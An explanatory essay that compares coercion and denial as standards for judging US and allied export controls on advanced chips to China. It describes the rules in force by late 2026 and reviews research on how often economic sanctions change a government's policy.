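# Coercion and Denial as Standards for Judging Technology Export Controls

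## What technology export controls are and what they restrict today

An export control is a rule that bans selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The United States and its allies applied such rules to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Since 2018 the United States has built up a new set against China, mostly on advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of those machines, have added controls of their own.

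Technology export controls can aim to coerce a government into changing its policy or to deny it a capability. Critics often object that chip controls look like a kind of economic sanction and will probably fail as well, because research finds that sanctions seldom make a government change its policy. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article comparing the Cold War controls with the present ones, mentions these long-standing doubts about sanctions. It also describes newer scholarship which holds that Washington's grip on key technologies gives it the power both to coerce its adversaries and to deny them capabilities. If a chip control is meant to keep chips out of Chinese data centres whatever Beijing's policy is, counting policy changes may be the wrong test.

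Coercion is the use of a restriction, or the threat of one, to make a government change its policy. Under the coercion standard, a restriction works if the target (the restricted state) changes its policy as the sender (the state imposing the restriction) demands. For example, a parent coerces a teenager by taking away their phone until their homework is done.

Denial means using a restriction to keep a capability from the target, whatever policy the target follows. Under the denial standard, a restriction works to the extent that the target has less of the capability, or gets it later or at higher cost, than it would have without the restriction. For example, a parent who locks the medicine cabinet is practising denial. The lock works without the toddler's agreement, and it has mostly succeeded if it holds for three years.

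### How an export control works

The American system has the longest reach, and most of the dispute is about it. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad authority to control exports and does not expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and decides on licences.

Export controls start with a list of goods, the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code and a technical description that companies can check their products against. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) describes four entries that the Bureau of Industry and Security added in October 2022, covering advanced computing chips, the computers and components that contain them, certain chipmaking equipment, and related software. Because the descriptions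 are technical, a manufacturer can sometimes redesign a product to fall just outside them, and the bureau then has to rewrite the entry.

An entry on the list means that a seller may need a licence, not that sales are banned. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item, the destination country, the buyer and the intended use. For chips, the important category is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The requirement can apply to the first shipment out of the United States, to a later shipment from one foreign country to another, and to a transfer between two companies in the same foreign country. Officials can approve an application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Depending on how they treat applications, the same entry can work as a near-total ban in one year and a routine formality in another.

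As well as listing goods, the bureau can use the 2018 act to list foreign companies and people it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and restrict sales to them. The best known of these lists is the Entity List. A seller may need a licence to supply a company on it even with goods that a neighbouring company could buy without one. The October 2022 rules also restricted people as well as products. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* includes limits on the activities of "US persons" in its summary of the rules.

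Other countries manufacture most advanced chips, so controlling only goods shipped from the United States would have limited effect. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US licensing to certain foreign-made goods if the maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce them. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines. If the chip meets the listed description, the factory needs a US licence to send it to China, even though nothing in the order passes through the United States. The rule has several versions. According to WorldECR (2024), the bureau added two in December 2024, one covering foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for Macau or a D:5 country, and the other covering goods derived from US technology and bound for particular companies on the Entity List. Washington can enforce such rules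 against foreign firms because it can add violators to the Entity List too, which cuts them off from American suppliers.

### Why chips suit this kind of control

Many firms work on an AI chip before anyone can train a model on it. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software. A factory, called a foundry if it makes chips that other firms have designed, then builds the circuit layer by layer on a silicon wafer, using chipmaking tools such as lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory chip that feeds it data. The processor and memory then go into a server in a data centre, where they add to compute, the industry's term for the processing power available for training and running AI systems.

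At several of these steps, buyers have very few suppliers to choose from. Supply is most concentrated in extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method used for the most advanced chips, where ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines. They cost over $100 million each, and AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that only a handful of companies have acquired any. Chipmaking tools as a whole are only slightly less concentrated. Citing industry figures for 2024, American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts 41 percent of the value added in the United States, 24 percent in Europe and 24 percent in Japan, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries, including China.

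At the far end of the chain, chips from three American companies provided 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to the same analysis: Nvidia 67 percent, Google 18 and Amazon 11. These companies design the chips and leave most of the manufacturing to others, mainly in Taiwan. The five most important places divide the work roughly as follows.

| Supplier | Main place in the chain | Leading firms |
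|---|---|---|
| United States | Design software, chipmaking tools, design of AI chips; some fabrication and memory | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (tools); Nvidia (AI chips); Intel (fabrication); Micron (memory) |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, including all EUV machines | ASML |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools | Tokyo Electron |
| South Korea | Memory, including most high-bandwidth memory; some advanced fabrication | SK Hynix, Samsung |
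| Taiwan | Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC |

A government that controls one scarce step in production can interrupt everything downstream of it. This would not work for a good like wheat or crude oil, which dozens of countries sell. But no single government controls every scarce step. More than half of the value in chipmaking tools is added outside the United States, and most advanced fabrication also takes place abroad. Washington therefore has to use the foreign direct product rule, persuade its allies to pass their own rules, or do both.

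Compute also differs from the other inputs to an AI system. American Action Forum counts data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people among China's advantages, and calls compute one of the few inputs that is both scarce and open to supply-chain controls. Chips are physical objects that must be made and shipped, but they are small, and a customer can use them over the internet from another continent. Much of the latest round of rules dealt with that difficulty.

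### The controls on China from 2018 to 2024

The current round of export controls began with EUV machines. According to AI Frontiers, the United States started urging the Netherlands in 2018 to restrict sales of them to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which is partly state-owned. The Dutch government blocked the sale of SMIC's first EUV machine, which was due to arrive in 2019. Also in 2019, the Trump administration barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, without a licence.

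On 7 October 2022 the United States widened the target of its export controls from particular companies to an industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described limits on China's ability both to purchase and to manufacture certain high-end chips. A ban on chips alone would have left Chinese factories free to buy the tools to make replacements, and Chinese AI companies could have kept importing the chips if only the tools had been banned.

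Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls in 2023. AI Frontiers calls these similar to the American controls, and they do cover similar kinds of goods. Both countries restricted advanced lithography equipment, and the Dutch list included some older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines as well as EUV. But their legal scope was much narrower. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Japan required licences for 23 types of technology, had no counterpart to the Entity List, and did not single out China. The Dutch controls applied to a small number of products and did not single out China either. Neither country extended its controls to goods abroad, as the United States does, so a company could keep selling to China through an overseas subsidiary. South Korea and Taiwan have also enforced export controls, which AI Frontiers describes as having loopholes.

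The United States tightened its own rules on 17 October 2023. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 limits by making slower versions of its best chips for Chinese customers, and the new technical thresholds covered those versions. They also covered products such as the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card popular with video-game players. CSIS reports that Nvidia decided within two days to limit the card's distribution in China.

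On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a third large package, with new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool. It also added 140 names to the Entity List, among them Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones. The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which the earlier rules had not covered. As with processors, the control uses a technical threshold, here based on how much data the memory can move per second for each square millimetre of chip. An exception allows shipments to certain American and allied facilities.

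### The rules in force in December 2026

Since then the government has both tightened and loosened the rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on listed companies to foreign firms in which they own at least 50 percent, so that a listed company could no longer buy through a subsidiary. Two months later it suspended that measure until 9 November 2026, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

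The licence requirements of 2022 to 2024 on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China still form the core of the system, but since January 2026 officials have considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It closes a gap in the earlier rules, under which a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent one in a data centre abroad.

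Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips, whatever the destination, if they know the chips will serve a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that operate as one linked system count together, which stops an operator from avoiding the requirement by splitting a large Chinese customer across several small sites. The requirement also applies if an operator imports the chips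 for some other purpose and takes on the Chinese customer later. Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be sent on to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is from a restricted country. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign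 direct product rule for advanced chips.

Some of this may still change, since the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster considers several of its assertions about the legality of past data-centre arrangements open to challenge. Meanwhile, enforcement has gone ahead under the older powers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. ASML still does business in China under the existing rules. The MATCH Act could end that business, but it was still a bill in Congress on 26 November, when *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported the Dutch trade minister's objections.

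## How often sanctions change a government's policy

Critics who say that chip controls will fail because sanctions fail rely on research on how often sanctions have worked. Estimates range from about one case in twenty to more than half. Researchers disagree about what counts as success, how much the sanctions must have contributed to it, and whether to include threats that the sender never had to carry out.

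### The scoring rule behind the 34 percent

Most of the argument goes back to one dataset. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, who had worked on sanctions at the US Treasury in the late 1970s, began work on it in 1982, when the common view was that sanctions never work. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador after a coup in 2000.

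*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gives each case two scores from 1 to 4. The first rates the policy result: 1 if the sender failed, 2 if the outcome was unclear but possibly positive, 3 if the sender achieved part of its goals, and 4 if it achieved most or all of them. The second rates what the sanctions contributed to that result: 1 for a negative contribution, 2 for little or none, 3 for a substantial one, and 4 for a decisive one. The book multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success.

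The sanctions against South Africa over apartheid have a policy result of 4 because apartheid ended. The authors judge that the sanctions contributed substantially, which is a 3, so the score is 4 × 3 = 12, a success. In Haiti, the United States and the United Nations wanted General Raoul Cédras out of power, and he left, so the policy result is also 4. But the sanctions had set off an outflow of desperate migrants to the United States, and the authors call their contribution negative, which is a 1. The score is 4 × 1 = 4, which counts as a failure even though the policy goal was met.

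Since 4 × 2 is only 8, a case can reach 9 only with at least a 3 on both scales. The sender must have achieved at least part of its goal, and the sanctions must have done more than a little to bring that about. How much more is unclear, because the chapter on method calls the contribution behind a score of 9 "substantial" and the concluding chapter calls it "modest". The authors took their scores largely from earlier scholars' verdicts on each case, and they acknowledge that this involves a good deal of subjective judgement.

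The figure most people quote, 34 percent, comes from the 1990 second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which found 40 successes in 115 cases. (The percentage is calculated as 41 out of 120 because a few cases are counted twice.) The third edition also reports 34 percent, after splitting its 174 cases into 204 observations because some sanctions had several targets or goals. The success rate depends heavily on what the sender wanted.

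| Sender's main goal | Observations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change, such as giving up territory | 33 | 10 | 30% |
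| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Without the modest goals, the overall rate drops to 30 percent.

### Pape's recount

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these figures were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes in the second edition and kept a case only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sender threatened or imposed the sanctions before the target changed course, and there was no more credible explanation for the change, such as an invasion. When a concession came long after the sanctions but soon after a military threat, Pape credited the threat unless the target's own leaders had said otherwise at the time.

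Pape struck out 35 of the 40 cases, 18 of them because force had settled the dispute. In six of the 18, the target suffered a military defeat, as when the Indian army overran Hyderabad in four days in 1948. In another seven, the target gave way to a military threat. One of these was the League of Nations' dispute with Greece in 1925, in which the League had rejected sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration. The other five were foreign-backed coups, including the one in which South Vietnamese generals killed President Ngo Dinh Diem.

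In another eight cases, Pape found no real concession. President Nasser of Egypt, for instance, briefly toned down his attacks on the United States, then resumed them more harshly than before. Six cases were commercial disputes, four of them about compensation for property that a government had seized. Pape left the last three undecided. In one of these, South Africa put Lesotho under severe economic pressure and also sent in commandos, and either would probably have been enough on its own.

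The five survivors are a modest collection:

- The Soviet Union released six British nationals accused of spying (1933).
- South Korea cancelled the purchase of a nuclear reprocessing plant under US and Canadian pressure (1975–76).
- Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, after pressure from the Arab League (1979).
- El Salvador agreed not to release three men convicted of murdering Americans (1987).
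- Nepal agreed to consult India on defence after India partly closed the border (1989–90).

Pape's "less than 5 percent" comes from 5 successes in 115 cases, or a little over 4 percent. He also calculates the rate after removing 30 entries that he thinks do not belong in the dataset, including embargoes that aimed only to weaken an enemy and demanded no change of policy. The success rate for the remaining 85 cases is 6 percent, or 9 percent if the three undecided cases count as successes.

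Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied in 1998 that Pape had misunderstood the study's purpose. The study examined whether and how sanctions contributed to an outcome, while Pape was asking whether they caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The study's third edition kept the multiplication rule and the threshold of 9, and restated that sanctions need not determine the outcome to count as a success.

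The two readings differ widely on Suriname. The Netherlands withdrew its aid in 1982, and Hufbauer and colleagues cite that decision as an example of a sanctions contribution scored 3. Pape concludes that Suriname's ruler, Desi Bouterse, gave way because of the military threat from guerrillas. Both explanations could be true, but Pape's rules would then count the case as a success for force and give the sanctions no credit.

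Pape's method is also biased, but downward. He checked the 40 reported successes for false ones but did not check the other cases for false failures, so his count of successes could only fall. Although Hufbauer and colleagues put the success rate at 34 percent and Pape puts it at 5, they partly agree. Hufbauer and colleagues write that when a sender wants a major policy change or a weaker enemy, sanctions are seldom enough to achieve even a modest part of the aim without force or the threat of it. The higher figure is more relevant to a government that wants to know whether sanctions can help a wider campaign. Pape's figure is much closer to the truth for a government that hopes sanctions will work alone, and most of his five successes were over small matters.

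### What the newer databases record

Both of these counts stop before the use of sanctions expanded greatly. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the Global Sanctions Database, which holds 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The number of sanctions programmes in force worldwide rose from about 200 to about 600 in the last decade of that period.

The database classifies cases that have ended as total success, partial success, negotiated settlement or failure. It bases these outcomes on public documents and senders' announcements, and does not separately score how much the sanctions contributed. Senders have a reason to declare victory when they lift a sanction, and Felbermayr and colleagues warn that a sender's aims may have changed after many years. The success rates therefore probably overstate how often sanctions work.

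A harder problem is that many of the cases are unfinished. Defending human rights is the most common aim, with 455 cases. About 40 percent of these are still in place, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success, about 5 percent ended in a settlement and about 15 percent failed. The success rate is therefore about 40 percent if the open cases count as "no success yet", and about two in three if they are left out. Neither figure is wrong, but the second ignores cases in which a target may have held out for decades. Of the sanctions that began in the 2020s, 95 percent are still in place, as are 5.4 percent of those that began in the 1950s.

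Success rates for each objective are more informative than any overall rate. Outside security matters, sanctions that demand a change in a specific policy, the objective closest to coercion in the strict sense, fail most often. Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than sanctions meant to end one. Attempts to destabilise a regime usually fail and are now rare, though they made up more than 20 percent of the total in the 1950s.

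None of these datasets clearly separates coercion from the other things a sender may want. A government may impose sanctions to satisfy its own voters, to warn other countries, or to make some activity harder for the target. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group that studies United Nations sanctions, designed its database to address this difficulty. The database covers targeted sanctions, such as arms embargoes, travel bans and asset freezes, but not embargoes on a country's whole economy. It divides each set of sanctions into episodes. A new episode usually starts when the Security Council passes a resolution that changes the type of sanction, the target or the purpose.

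The researchers assess each episode against up to three purposes: coercing the target into changing its behaviour, constraining it by making the forbidden activity harder or more expensive, and sending a signal by stating a norm and stigmatising whoever broke it. For each purpose, they score the outcome from 1 to 5 and the contribution of the UN sanctions from 0 to 5. They call the sanctions effective only if the outcome scores 4 or 5 and the contribution scores at least 3. A score of 3 for outcome and at least 3 for contribution counts as mixed.

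Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that the sanctions they studied were effective at coercing 10 percent of the time, at constraining 27 percent and at signalling 27 percent. The average effectiveness rate over 63 cases was 22 percent.

The 10 percent rate of effective coercion for UN sanctions is much lower than Hufbauer's 34 percent, partly because the threshold is stricter. An episode counts as effective only if it meets most of the Security Council's objectives. Significant concessions that fall short of this are classed as "mixed", whereas Hufbauer and colleagues accept partial achievement of the sender's goal. The UN's targets are also unusually resistant to pressure. Many are rebel factions or terrorist organisations, and some are fighting for survival.

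The comparison between coercing and constraining also needs care because the two outcome scales measure different things. A target reaches 4 on the constraint scale if its costs rise, it makes minor changes of strategy, or it shows signs of financial or logistical trouble, all of which can happen without it giving up its policy. Constraint, which is closely related to denial, is therefore an easier standard to meet. A sender that wants only to constrain can reasonably count a 4 as success, but the higher success rate for constraint does not show that the same sanctions would have worked better as coercion.

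### Threats that work leave little trace

All the figures so far come mainly from sanctions that were imposed. This is a serious gap, because a target that is going to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin.

Suppose a country threatens ten governments with sanctions. Six concede at once because they would rather do so than bear the sanctions. The country imposes sanctions on the other four, and one of them then gives in. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds one success in four, while one who also counts threats finds seven in ten. The first researcher scored the cases correctly, but the result reflects a selection effect because the sample includes only governments that had already resisted the threat.

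*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) presents a theory of sanctions and then tests it. In the basic model, the sender makes a demand and threatens to cut off some trade or finance. The target either complies or refuses, and if it refuses, the sender either backs down or carries out the threat. Sanctions hurt both sides, so both would gain from a deal that avoids them. If each side knew exactly what the other would tolerate, and they could divide the disputed issue however they liked, every threat would succeed and nobody would ever impose sanctions.

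Real disputes differ from this in several ways. The sender may not know how determined the target is, and the target has reason to exaggerate. The target may think the sender is bluffing. Some issues, such as who controls a territory, are hard to split. Two rivals that expect to quarrel again may also refuse a deal they would otherwise accept, because each fears that a concession now will leave it weaker next time. These are the disputes that lead to sanctions, and they tend to end in deadlock for the same reasons.

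This is hard to test because a threat that works in private may leave no record. Only five of the 116 cases in Hufbauer's second edition ended at the threat stage. Drezner therefore studied disputes in which American law makes the threat public. He gathered 195 cases in which the United States had threatened or imposed sanctions to open foreign markets, enforce labour standards or protect the environment.

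| What the United States wanted | Successes when it only threatened | Successes when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Better labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference across all 195 cases is statistically significant, although for the trade disputes alone it is just short of significance at the 10 percent level. More than two thirds of the disputes ended without sanctions. A study of the imposed sanctions alone would have found a success rate of 42 percent, while the rate for the whole group was 59 percent.

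These are mostly commercial and regulatory disputes, which Pape excludes, and they do not show that a threat would change a government's policy on national security. Drezner answers that higher stakes should lower the success rates of both threats and imposed sanctions without closing the gap between them. He has some evidence from security disputes. For Russia in the 1990s, he counted 39 uses or threats of sanctions, of which 59 percent succeeded. The institute that publishes the Hufbauer data listed five over the same period, of which 40 percent succeeded.

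Pape's own short list also offers some support. Two of the five successes he accepted, South Korea and El Salvador, are among the five cases that ended at the threat stage, before any sanctions were imposed. However, Hufbauer's data include two more successes of this kind, against Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, and Pape attributes both to military threats.

A later dataset, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, records threats more systematically. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, targets changed their policies in more than half of its cases when threats are counted along with impositions. Even this may understate how often sanctions work, because it may leave out governments that never started a nuclear programme or an invasion because they expected sanctions. Drezner points out that there is also a bias towards overstating success, since a sender that expects to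 fail may never make the threat.

The selection effect is a stronger defense of sanctions as a general tool than of any particular sanction. Senders have a reason to carry out some threats that they expect to fail, because otherwise nobody would believe the next one. But once a target has ignored the threat and endured the first months of sanctions, it is like one of the four stubborn governments in the example, so the lower success rates apply to it rather than the high rate for threats.

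### Why success comes early or seldom

The timing of successes and failures fits this account. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40 percent of successes in changing a target's behaviour come in the first year, while about 60 percent of failures last more than three years. Pape found the same tendency in a much smaller set of cases. His five successes and three undecided cases lasted 14 months on average, while the 18 cases decided by force lasted 30 months.

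Some of this is the selection effect continuing after sanctions begin. Governments that care least about the disputed policy drop it first, so those still under sanctions care more. Failure also makes sanctions last longer, since a sender normally lifts sanctions that have worked and may keep the others for decades. The length of the American embargo on Cuba, for example, did not cause its failure. Long campaigns can also succeed, as the one against apartheid did, so the figures do not prove that a sender should give up after a year.

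Targets of sanctions adapt over time. Companies find other suppliers and customers, and workers and capital move into industries that replace the missing imports. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions on Iran raised production in some of its agricultural sectors by up to 30 percent. They also describe how China and India took over Russia's oil trade from Europe, with their share of Russia's crude exports rising from 26 percent in 2021 to close to 75 percent in early 2023. A target that expects sanctions can start adapting beforehand, by stockpiling or by reducing its dependence on the sender.

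Adjustment also has a political effect. An economy under sanctions may begin to grow again while still smaller than it was before them, and people who see it growing may conclude that the worst is over. The government can gain support by blaming foreigners for the hardship. It can also choose who suffers. In Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled and had the power to change the policy, black people's incomes fell during the sanctions while whites' standard of living rose.

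### What raises the odds

Hufbauer and colleagues argue that a target will give in if defying the sender would hurt it more than complying. Most of the conditions for success that researchers have found change how much one of these two choices would hurt the target.

How much a government loses by complying depends largely on the demand. Releasing a prisoner is a small concession, but a ruler who gives up power may lose his life, which is a greater loss than any trade embargo can impose. This is the simplest explanation for why sanctions succeed 51 percent of the time when the goal is modest and about 30 percent of the time otherwise. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that targets also comply more readily with precise demands, such as holding an election or handing over a suspect, than with a general demand to improve human rights.

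Researchers disagree more about whether costlier sanctions work better. In the third edition's statistical analysis, the economic cost to the target is one of the more reliable predictors of success. In the modest cases, successful sanctions cost the target twice as much as failed ones. Pape found no significant relationship in his recoded data. Only eight of his cases cost the target at least 4.6 percent of its national product, and Nepal, the one clear success among them, had the smallest loss. Iraq lost 48 percent of its national product to sanctions for over five years and still did not yield. The two findings are easier to reconcile if, as Felbermayr and colleagues argue, cost matters only in relation to what is at stake. A 2 percent loss may be enough to make a government release a prisoner but not give up a province.

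Trade with the target gives the sender something to cut off. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions succeed almost half the time when this trade exceeds 10 percent of the target's economic output, compared with a third of the time overall. Hufbauer and colleagues instead measure the sender's share of the target's trade and find a much weaker relationship, with an average share of 33 percent in successes and 29 percent in failures. The choice of measure seems to matter because a sender can dominate a country's foreign trade and still have little leverage over it if the country trades very little.

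Relations before the dispute make a larger difference. In the third edition, sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases when sender and target had been on cordial terms, 33 percent when relations had been neutral and 19 percent when they had been hostile. Only nine successes came against hostile targets, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it. Friendly targets have more to lose from a dispute, and they worry less that a concession will invite further demands.

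Democracies also give in to sanctions more often than autocracies, in 47 percent of cases compared with 28 percent. People hurt by sanctions in a democracy can organise against the policy or vote the government out, while an autocrat can shift the losses onto opponents and protect the army and the party.

The evidence on allied support is mixed. When more countries impose sanctions, the target has fewer ways around them, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk consider strong multilateral commitment a condition of success. Hufbauer and colleagues think people exaggerate its importance. In their data, international cooperation makes little difference for modest demands, but for major ones, such as giving up territory, senders had it in far more of the successes than the failures. A rich ally of the target can offset much of the sanctions' effect, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Combining measures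 also seems to help, because no type of targeted sanction was effective on its own in the UN cases.

All these conditions are less certain than the percentages suggest. Most of the figures compare one factor at a time, but democracies, friends and close trading partners are often the same countries. When Hufbauer and colleagues controlled for several factors at once, some that they had thought important were no longer statistically significant. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the data from an earlier edition and found problems that significantly affect that edition's policy advice. The subgroups are also very small. The third edition has only 33 observations of "other major policy changes", so its success rates for that category, 9 percent against autocracies and zero against countries already on hostile terms with the sender, are weak evidence.

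## What it means to deny a rival a technology

Strategists use the word "denial" in two senses. One is a form of coercion, so it fails if the target never gives in.

The coercive sense of "denial" comes from the study of bombing and nuclear weapons after the Second World War. Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), a book on air power, distinguishes coercion by punishment from coercion by denial. An air force that bombs cities is using punishment to persuade the enemy's government that the war is not worth the pain. If it destroys an invading army's supply lines, it is using denial to persuade the government that the invasion cannot succeed. In both cases, the bombing coerces only if the enemy decides to stop.

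Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces the other, older sense of denial to the nineteenth century, when countries such as Britain came to depend on sea trade. Naval theorists such as Alfred Thayer Mahan and Julian Corbett used "sea denial" to mean successfully disrupting an enemy's sea routes. Zilincik calls this the control tradition, because the enemy loses control, meaning freedom of action or movement. For example, a minefield across a harbour mouth keeps ships inside even if their admiral is still determined to sail.

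The two traditions differ on whether denial should be visible. A coercer usually wants it to be, since the opponent has to notice it and draw the right conclusion. In the control tradition, a surprise strike is often enough. Export controls also have to be public, but mainly because exporters need to know what they may sell.

Zilincik also points out that restricting an opponent's freedom of action may not frustrate its objectives. Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war, advised generals to put their own soldiers where they could not retreat, so that they would fight harder. An enemy who surrounds those soldiers restricts their movement but serves the general's purpose. Conversely, a society that becomes more resilient to terrorism denies terrorists the effect they want, although they can still carry out attacks.

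Denying a rival a technology can mean denying it a good, the capability that the good provides, or the objective that the capability serves. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to train a large AI model to plan military logistics. Refusing an export licence denies it a good, in this case a shipment of American chips. The laboratory loses the capability to train the model only if it cannot get enough compute from smuggled chips, Chinese chips or a rented data centre. Even then, the army may reach its objective with a smaller model or better human planners. The denial standard applies to the capability. Counting refused shipments would overstate a control's success, and judging the control by whether it stopped China's military modernisation would miss the possibility that it slowed part of it.

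### Which sense fits the chip controls

The debate about chips mostly uses "denial" in the control tradition's sense. Kilcrease (2026) explains this sense most clearly in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a study of 20 American pressure campaigns published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Kilcrease writes that technology denial is "generally not meant to be coercive". It limits a rival's military capabilities well before any crisis, so that the rival has fewer options if one comes.

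American practice has largely matched this description. According to Kilcrease, officials did not expect the controls to make China stop seeking military advantage, and they did not offer to ease the controls if it stopped. Until recently they treated the controls as non-negotiable. Important officials in the Biden administration thought that American policy could not change China, and that the United States should defend its own interests and shape the conditions in which China acts. Officials who believed this had little reason to design the controls to coerce China.

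The naval analogy is imperfect. In the control tradition, the weaker side uses denial when it cannot control the sea itself, but the United States and its allies are the stronger side in advanced chips. Denial also overlaps somewhat with coercion. Kilcrease thinks that technology denial may deter a war as well as constrain it, and deterrence belongs to the coercion tradition because it depends on the opponent's judgement. But a chip control that leaves China with worse missiles still helps the United States in a war, even if it did not deter Beijing from starting one.

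Licensing officials use "denial" in a third sense. A "presumption of denial" means they will normally refuse an application. But a refusal does not deny China the technology if the buyer finds an equally good chip elsewhere.

### Sanctions, trade wars and economic warfare

Governments can use the same trade restriction for different purposes. Pape divides economic pressure into three strategies by purpose, each with its own measure of intensity.

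| Strategy | What the sender wants | How to measure the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | A change in the target's political behaviour | Loss of national product over time |
| Trade war | Better terms of trade for the sender | Change in the price the target receives or pays for a good |
| Economic warfare | A militarily weaker target | Change in the target's military production |

Economic sanctions work by making the target poorer. Its government may decide that the disputed policy is not worth the economic harm, or its people may overthrow the government or force it to concede. In a trade war, a state also threatens economic harm, but the dispute is about wealth. In Pape's example, an American threat against China over human rights is an economic sanction, while a threat over copyright is part of a trade war.

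Economic warfare differs from both because the sender does not need the target to agree to anything. A smaller economy can support fewer weapons and soldiers. Pape writes that if economic warfare coerces at all, it does so by persuading the target that its weaker forces cannot achieve some political goal. *Bombing to Win* calls this kind of coercion denial, but in economic warfare it is a by-product of weakening the target's forces.

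Chip controls come closest to a fourth strategy, the strategic embargo, which Pape mentions only in a footnote as a special case of economic warfare. The sender withholds particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in the target's military capabilities, but leaves most of the target's economy alone. For a fuller comparison, Pape refers readers to Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), a book about CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc. Economic containment is the broader policy of holding back a rival's power through economic warfare, a strategic embargo or both.

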